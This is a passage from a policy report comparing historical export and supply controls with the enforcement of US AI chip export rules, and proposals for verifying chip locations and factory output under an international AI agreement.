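It is hard to measure how much the missile regime or the Australia Group has slowed weapons programmes, because successful programmes eventually become visible, while governments seldom announce that they gave up because they could not find a part. Judging the groups only by their known failures would therefore be unfair, but there is little public evidence that they caused long delays.

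### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol (1987) limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Manufacturers were already working on substitutes when governments signed the treaty.

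The Montreal Protocol's first targets were modest, but in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main chemicals by 2000. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from countries outside the Protocol, and later to stop exporting to them. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, one purpose of these bans was to keep companies from moving their factories to countries that had not signed.

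The restrictions also gave other countries a reason to join. A country that needed CFCs for refrigerators but did not make them would lose most of its suppliers if it stayed out, but could keep buying them during the phase-out if it joined. This was a form of conditional supply, although the members also planned to abolish CFCs. Developing countries got more time than rich ones to complete the phase-out, and a Multilateral Fund helped them pay for new technology.

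A country that followed the rules could avoid the trade restrictions without joining. According to IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, a committee examined data from non-members to decide which deserved an exemption. Australia's uranium policy, by contrast, gives no such assurance to a country that meets its conditions.

A study by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called the treaty's use of trade restrictions novel. At the time, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, and every UN member has since done so. The trade restrictions probably contributed, but so did the money and extra time for developing countries. All of these measures encouraged countries to join, so it is difficult to say how many would have done so without the threat to their supplies.

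Substitutes usually undermine an embargo, but they helped the Montreal Protocol. The Soviet Union no longer needed the sellers that had refused it once it learned to make its own pipe. Under the Protocol, governments wanted buyers to replace CFCs because the chemicals themselves did the damage, and a refrigerator company that found a replacement no longer needed to break the agreement. Chemical companies could also hope to earn money from the replacements, while a company that refuses to sell an enrichment plant usually just loses a customer.

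Compliance was still imperfect. Smugglers built a thriving black market in CFCs during the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had unexpectedly risen, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The campaign group EIA (2025) notes that the treaty's bodies then identified a range of weaknesses in its institutions. The scientists had found the increase by sampling the air, which would not reveal an illegal sale of machine tools or chips.

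### Two suppliers of drug ingredients

None of these cases allows a clear comparison of a market before and after it lost its main suppliers. A police action in the United States comes closer, but it concerned an illegal drug market inside one country, so no government had to persuade another to cooperate, and the buyers were criminals rather than states.

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals used to make methamphetamine. A new law had made this easier by allowing the agency to revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) uses the sudden closure as a natural experiment to study the effects of an abrupt cut in supply.

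The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines dropped by half and admissions for treatment by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people arrested fell by 55 per cent. However, there was no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to its original level within four months. Purity, hospital and treatment admissions, and arrests took longer, but they had nearly recovered within eighteen months. Judging by price alone would therefore have made the market's recovery seem much faster than it was.

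A broader review suggests that the concentration of supply mattered. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, found 26 studies of 37 interventions, most of them in the United States. They judged 14 of the interventions effective:

| Type of intervention | Number | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |
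| Regulating wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Regulating retail sales | 25 | 7 |

These results fit the idea that it is easier to disrupt a market through a few large suppliers than through many small ones, but they are weaker evidence than they look because some of the interventions overlap. The review lists the 1995 closures and the 1995 law separately, with falls in purity of about 70 and 68 percentage points, but these are probably mostly the same fall. About a quarter of the studies also had a high risk that some other event had influenced the result.

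The ineffective measures targeted chemicals that producers were not using, focused on small producers, or failed because producers found new sources. American restrictions on retail sales in the mid-2000s had the last two problems. One study in the review, by Freylejer and Orr, estimated that the restrictions more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. But imports from Mexico took a larger share of the market, which offset 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on prices.

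The most durable result came from controlling a substitute. Cocaine producers could replace a regulated chemical with an unregulated one, and American production and exports of the replacement surged in the early 2000s. After the United States regulated the replacement too, in 2006, the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 per cent, with little or no recovery in the following years. It is hard to be sure that the rule caused the whole decline, but the result suggests that controls last longer when they also cover the obvious alternative.

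The wider methamphetamine market continued to adapt. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, reports that worldwide seizures of the drug tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the reported amount of precursors intercepted fell by 85 per cent. It attributes this partly to larger producers and to production moving to countries with weaker controls, and partly to changes in how countries report.

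### Comparing the cases

The table treats the pipe embargo separately from CoCom because both the product and the agreement among suppliers were so different.

| Case | Number of suppliers | Substitutes | Agreement among suppliers | Duration of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, advanced machines and computers | Few, mostly in allied countries | Often difficult to make | Veto on sales, but uneven enforcement | Controls lasted 44 years, with an uncertain effect |
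| Pipe embargo, 1962 | Several countries | Soviet-made pipe | Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling | About a year |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Varies by product | Vary by product | Shared list, but any member can block additions | Unknown |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Few for long-range missiles, many for small drones | Easy to find for small drones | 35 members, with North Korea outside | Unknown |
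| Australia Group and Chemical Weapons Convention | Many | Often available from other sellers | 43 in the group, nearly all countries in the Convention | Unknown |
| Montreal Protocol | A few large companies | On the way, and encouraged | Eventually universal | Lasting, with some illegal production |
| Drug precursors, 1995 | Two with over half the supply | New sources within months | Not needed, as one government acted | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity |

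These cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially since several factors changed together. The Montreal Protocol dealt with few suppliers, but it also had promising substitutes, money for poorer countries and companies that could profit from the change. Any one of these might have made a large difference. The durations can't be compared directly either, because a late pipeline and a weaker drug are very different outcomes.

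The cases can still rule out some simple claims. The methamphetamine market recovered within two years of losing the suppliers of more than half of an input, so closing such suppliers does not guarantee a lasting shortage. Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol cheaper to obey, so they do not always weaken an agreement. A government's veto over exports does not prevent a sale that a company hides from it.

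The quick recoveries are a poor basis for predicting how long a ban on advanced chip-making machines would last. Drug producers needed another source of a fairly ordinary chemical, and the Soviet Union needed more steel pipe. A country without access to EUV lithography would have to reproduce a machine that took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop.

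## How well have the controls on AI chips been enforced?

The United States and its allies control almost every stage of making advanced AI chips. Even so, Chinese companies have smuggled in hundreds of thousands of chips that American law bars them from buying, and have rented others in data centres abroad. The American government has also changed which chips China may buy several times, and has sometimes held back from acting against companies it suspected.

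### Who can refuse a sale

The table lists the main suppliers at each stage and the governments that can most directly stop them from selling. It uses Fishman's 2026 figure for Nvidia.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share of supply | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | More than 85 per cent | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | The great majority of advanced AI chips | Taiwan |
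| Advanced packaging | TSMC | More than any rival | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | All | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, between them | South Korea for the first two, United States for Micron |

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could each hold up production by refusing export licences to their own companies. The United States can also restrict exports by foreign companies, under the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rule covers products made directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is American. The product need not contain anything American. Advanced chip factories depend on American equipment, so US officials can require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and another company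 sells from Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, extended the rule by adding two versions in October 2022, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*, and two more in December 2024. One of the 2024 versions covers certain chip-making equipment whenever any of 16 named companies takes part in the deal, even as a middleman.

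This authority extends to foreign companies' sales of goods made outside the United States. From 2020 to 2024, the German company Bosch sold about $72 million of such goods, sensors and car software, to the Chinese technology company Huawei and its affiliates without the required American licence. In June 2026 it agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Bosch, which reported the violation itself, has a large American business to protect, while a small trading firm set up for a few deals has much less to lose.

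### From a ban to licensed sales

BIS introduced the main controls in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened them a year later, describes their aim as keeping China from technologies it could use to "modernize its military capabilities". China never agreed to these limits, so their enforcement record shows how well suppliers can withhold a good, which is only part of enforcing an international agreement.

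Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar licence requirements for chip-making machines in 2023. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with terms that varied by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and took another 18 months to replace it.

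The government's policy on sales to China itself changed even more often. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences.

That December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for these sales would be refused with case-by-case review. The seller had to show that the export would not reduce the supply of chips to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen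 the American technology ecosystem".

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped selling H200s to China.

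Reversals like these make it harder to keep supplier countries cooperating. CoCom's members suspected one another of blocking sales for commercial reasons, and a Dutch or Japanese official whose country has given up sales to China at Washington's request could now ask why Nvidia should get licences.

### Counting smuggled chips

Researchers have to estimate the scale of chip smuggling from the cases that come to light. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) used a statistical model based on these cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, though the full range was 1 to 40 per cent.

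Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. Indictments and investigative journalism point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone to China illegally or disappeared by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power. Its 90 per cent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

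The lower figure is fairly solid because it rests on known cases, but the median depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Both groups extrapolate from known cases, so the second estimate does not independently confirm the first. Investigators may also be more likely to catch large or careless smugglers, so the known cases may not represent the rest.

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities, shipments routed via Southeast Asia, and companies whose ownership was hard to trace.

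American authorities have imposed some of their largest penalties on companies that sell tools for designing or making chips. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for sending machines to China through its Korean subsidiary without a licence. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million over illegal exports to Chinese organisations linked to military supercomputers.

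Once investigators suspected Applied Materials, they knew where to find it, and BIS could later make it audit its own exports. By contrast, investigators who discover that a server is missing may have to trace it through a chain of resellers in several countries.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It lists two to ten employees on LinkedIn, plus 25 "associated members". Its Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records described in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026).

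American officials suspect that some of these chips went on to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that passed through it to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and that Malaysia is investigating too.

Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers. NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links* quotes a company statement saying that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of violations. An inspection can confirm that chips are in a building on a given day, but it cannot rule out that others left earlier or that some will leave later.

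The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police checked Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. The dates of the trade records suggest that the Malaysian company kept buying until February 2026. If so, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not stop other companies from supplying it.

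BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

BIS blacklisted six related companies the same day, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted chips and that it would challenge the decision, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

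Even the effect of blacklisting Megaspeed is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out the footnote that usually extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, the omission could leave a large gap. A BIS spokesman replied in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now illegal, wherever the chip is made.

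### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it does not possess by renting computing time over the internet. As the controls tightened, investors built data centres in Southeast Asia and rented computing time to Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

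Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips in other countries appeared to be legal. In October 2023 BIS had forbidden sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not explicitly mention Chinese companies that only rented them.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A quarter of that would be about 700,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Very roughly, smuggled and rented chips together might provide half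 of China's supply, although the estimates cover different dates and each is uncertain.

Some of the best Chinese models may depend on these chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are banned from export to China. If DePue is right, the companies could have used smuggled chips, rented ones or both.

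BIS released a rule against this kind of renting on 16 November 2026. The rule was due to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives that date as 19 November, whereas ETV Bharat reported that the rule took effect immediately.

Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. This measure is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. This is almost fifty times the limit of 16 H100s in the draft treaty on superintelligence, but far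 below the many thousands of chips companies use to train their largest models.

The limit applies to everything a data centre provides to such companies, and BIS counts linked data centres as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one, because chips must constantly exchange data during training.

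The rule also requires a seller to find out who uses a data centre, and who owns those users, before shipping chips to it. If the operator will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew it needed a licence. This is conditional supply, since a data centre gets new chips only by showing who will use them.

The rule is weaker against chips already installed, because the threat of future restrictions means little to an operator that does not plan to buy more. Data centres that exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

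BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they file reports. Data centres are also exempt if they give Chinese companies computing power only for recommending products or content to those companies' users.

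The new rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

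BIS now says that its 2023 wording already covered some of these rentals, including those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies that read the wording differently to report themselves. Operators who relied on the earlier advice will probably consider this unfair, and may hesitate to trust BIS's guidance again.

### Three bills and Nvidia's objections

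Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Its leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December 2026, as Eastland reported for Bloomberg.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to them. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor the buyer's inventory. The MATCH Act, which covers chip-making machines, would have American officials first ask allies to match US restrictions, then impose the restrictions on foreign companies anyway. An earlier version would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines they had already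 sold to China, but the current one would allow this with American permission.

Neither chamber had voted on the combined package by early December. The House passed its own version of the defence bill on 22 July. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. A week earlier, a motion to begin debate on the Senate's version had failed, with 50 senators for it and 46 against. The three bills still have a good chance of passing, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for about half a century.

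Nvidia has resisted many of these measures. Huang has long argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States, and Kessler made a similar argument for the H200. The argument has some merit, because Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to switch to a domestic supplier. But the same chips could help the Chinese military, which the controls were meant to prevent.

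Another objection was that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible, as Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group. Nvidia itself weakened that argument on 30 November, when it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where the chips are. The announcement does not establish whether the software would hold up against an owner determined to deceive it.

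In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. A year later he told senators he believed smugglers were sending computers with Nvidia chips there (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He defended his earlier statement by saying that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to any company that diverted them.

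Lawmakers from both parties were unconvinced. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Huang conceded he had been slow to understand the company's place in geopolitics. Nvidia has formed a committee to oversee its export compliance.

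Nvidia had little commercial reason to look harder for resellers supplying China, because it earned revenue from the chips they bought. A government that relies on a dominant supplier to watch the market therefore has to check the supplier too.

### Resellers, a small agency and political choice

Much of the smuggling happens because so many companies handle AI chips after they are made. The chips pass through server makers, distributors, cloud companies and their customers, any of which may resell them. Rentals give still more users access to the chips, without a shipment for customs officers to inspect.

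This explanation fits Megaspeed less well. The company was little known, but its affiliate bought billions of dollars of equipment, so it was not hard to find among thousands of buyers. American investigators had found it by 2024. Checking the few dozen largest customers outside the United States would not have stopped every smuggler, but it might have detected some of the biggest losses.

BIS has only several hundred employees to oversee exports of everything from aircraft parts to AI chips, and its cases move slowly. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 but was not penalised for them until 2026. The November 2026 rule will add licence applications from five countries and from data centres worldwide. More staff would probably help, though it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from a lack of investigators rather than the complexity of the cases.

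Other failures resulted from policy choices. BIS added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026. During that time the government held off listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid angering Beijing, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder to evade the list through subsidiaries. It then suspended the change, and the suspension now runs until January 2027, according to the later notices listed on PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025).

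The approved sales may have mattered most. If most of the 880,000 chips were H200s, which perform about as many calculations per second as H100s, the government had agreed to let China buy more computing power in a few months than smugglers had probably delivered in total by the end of 2025. The sales would have been legal, so better enforcement could not have prevented them.

Politics also affected the timing of the Megaspeed decision. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 13 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. BIS added the company ten days later, more than a year after BIS agents had visited it.

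## How could few chip makers help enforce an international AI agreement?

China never accepted the American limits on AI chips, so BIS has to enforce them against a country that is trying to evade them. Under an international agreement, governments would promise to limit what they do with AI and to let inspectors check. Control over chips would help to catch and punish anyone who broke that promise. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how chip suppliers could support one.

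Most of these proposals build on Sastry and colleagues, who argue that hardware is the easiest ingredient of AI to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips of known speed. Concentrated supply strengthens all three properties, since governments can count or withhold chips at a few factories before they are shipped around the world. There are also fairly few chips to control. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

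### Which buyers would get chips

The most far-reaching proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Members could buy chips from one another as long as the coalition tracked the chips, while non-members would normally get none. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the consent of the coalition's whole executive council, because a country might otherwise join, build its own factories and then leave.

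*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries whose AI regulation met an international agency's standards. A country that lost access could regain it by complying. The plan has four phases: a chip registry, audits of who holds each chip, security features in the chips, and finally a refusal to supply countries outside the agreement. The first three would make today's export controls work better even if governments never agreed on the fourth.

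In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask less of suppliers. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they want chip controls mainly to stop terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need licences that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Sellers with a good record might be exempt, but only if they reported every resale or relocation. China might guard its chips for its own safety, much as Russia accepted American help to secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. Suppliers might be able to keep thousands of chips from a terrorist group even though they have failed to keep hundreds of thousands from China.

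Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and divided the technical work into three tasks. Inspectors must keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that someone has hidden. Concentrated supply helps most with new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this task is solvable today because governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved if tracking failed.

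### From the factory to the registry

Under the draft agreement, monitors would follow AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, and watch production of high-bandwidth memory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that inspectors could check whether a plant stays below an agreed output or makes only approved designs. Satellite images and electricity records could show whether a plant had shut down.

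The American inspectors at Votkinsk could work from the gate because they could identify a missile by its size and weight. A crate of AI chips looks much like a crate of other processors, so chip inspectors would need to see designs or test results. They could look for large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and for circuits specialised for the multiplication that AI relies on. If monitors could not track a plant's AI chips, the plant would have to stop making them.

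The coalition would also need a list of chips. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Under the draft agreement, each member would have 120 days to list the location, type and serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s. Members would then update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until its owner had destroyed it under supervision, so that owners couldn't declare working chips broken and sell them.

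A registry contains only what people report to it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks of shipping documents low for effectiveness, partly because smugglers can forge the documents. They rate visits to data centres highly, but smugglers can fool inspectors too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the machines run.

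Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner has secretly sold 10 per cent of its chips and replaced them with dummies, a random sample of 50 has about a 1 in 200 chance of missing every dummy. If the owner has sold just 1 per cent, the same sample will miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. An owner who had sold one of those chips could not return the real one.

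### What a signal's delay can prove

Inspectors can also check a chip's location over the internet. A server in a known place sends the chip a request, and the chip replies with a message signed using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server.

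Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. A reply after 4 milliseconds rules out mainland China, which is too far away for so fast a reply. A reply after 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres, an area that includes part of southern China. But a slow reply does not prove that the chip has left Malaysia, because indirect routes and network congestion also delay signals, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out.

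Using several servers narrows the area where a chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the overlap to disprove false claims about a chip's location, without trying to pinpoint it. Inspectors must also know where their own servers are. Of the 169 servers that responded in the paper's test, one replied so quickly that its registered location had to be wrong.

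Location verification is usually precise only to the level of a country, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), although a server close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. Country-level precision is enough to detect many illegal exports, but it cannot show that a chip is still in the right building. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. That cost looks manageable compared with the billions that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate alone spent on equipment.

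The check fails if someone extracts the secret key, because the owner can then move the chip abroad and leave a decoy to respond in its place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead, and their method worked in a small test on 24 chips. However, each run took about three seconds, so an owner who made the calculation 1 per cent faster would save 30 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 4,500 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could use such a speed-up to hide a move.

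Even a genuine reply shows only where a chip is, not who is renting it or what they are doing with it, so delay checks would not have exposed the Chinese companies that trained models in Southeast Asia. A chip in a crate cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks as a continuous first test and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

### An account of one factory's output

Location checks and registries are no help with a chip that never entered the records. To find those, inspectors could compare what goes into a factory with what comes out. Imagine a plant that processes 10,000 wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints chips, and fits 60 AI chips on each. If the yield, or share of chips that work, is 70 per cent, the plant produces:

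10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 chips

Now suppose the company reports a yield of 68 per cent. Its declared output falls to 408,000 chips, which lets it hide 12,000 working chips. To notice, an inspector would have to measure the yield to within two percentage points.

The figures are invented, but a gap of that size would matter. According to the draft agreement, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of training it prohibits. 12,000 hidden chips would need about a day if they were as powerful as H100s and worked together as efficiently.

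Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at plants that handle material as powder or liquid. They compare measurements of what enters, what leaves and what remains, and the figures never match exactly. In a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore does not rely on accounts alone. According to the draft agreement, the agency also uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

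Chips should be easier to account for because they come in whole units. The 10,000 wafers hold 600,000 chips, of which 420,000 work and 180,000 are rejects. A company that declared only 408,000 working chips would have to show inspectors 192,000 rejects, 12,000 more than it had. Requiring the plant to keep its rejects until inspectors had counted and destroyed them would therefore expose a false yield. To cheat, the company would have to obtain fake rejects or hide whole wafers.

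Records from other suppliers would provide a second check. If each chip needed six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the 12,000 hidden chips would need 72,000 stacks, and a memory maker would have to leave those out of its records too. A company could not easily cheat without help from a supplier in another country. The main obstacle may be that chip makers would not want foreign inspectors to learn their yields, which they guard closely for commercial reasons.

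### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Sastry and colleagues think chips may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect. Some steps in chip production have only one supplier, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59. Belfield gives the same numbers, but this adds no evidence because both papers take them from the same 2019 textbook.

An embargo would be much more likely to hold with six makers than with 59. If each maker independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing a forbidden sale, all six would refuse about 74 per cent of the time, while all 59 would refuse only about 5 per cent of the time.

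The comparison is a little unfair, though, because it sets the most concentrated steps in chip production against dual-use goods, which have more makers because ordinary industry also buys them. A better match for an EUV machine would be a complete enrichment plant, which very few companies or governments sell. Chip factories also use plenty of equipment that several companies make. The numbers are evidence that the chip industry has some exceptionally strong chokepoints, but not that chips as a whole are easier to control than nuclear goods.

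The comparison with nuclear weapons becomes weaker once someone has trained a model. Someone who obtains a weapon design still needs the fissile material, whereas someone who obtains a trained model can skip training, the most expensive stage, and run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed. Sastry and colleagues call this a significant limitation. If a model leaks, controlling new chips can do little to stop people from using it.

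Belfield argues that buyers cannot easily stockpile advanced chips, because newer ones soon make them obsolete. This argument is good for companies racing to build the best model, but weaker for the draft agreement, which bans training above a fixed amount of computation. Old chips can still contribute to a banned training run, only more slowly. If the agreement also slowed the development of new chips, old ones would stay useful for longer.

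### Chips that have already left the factory

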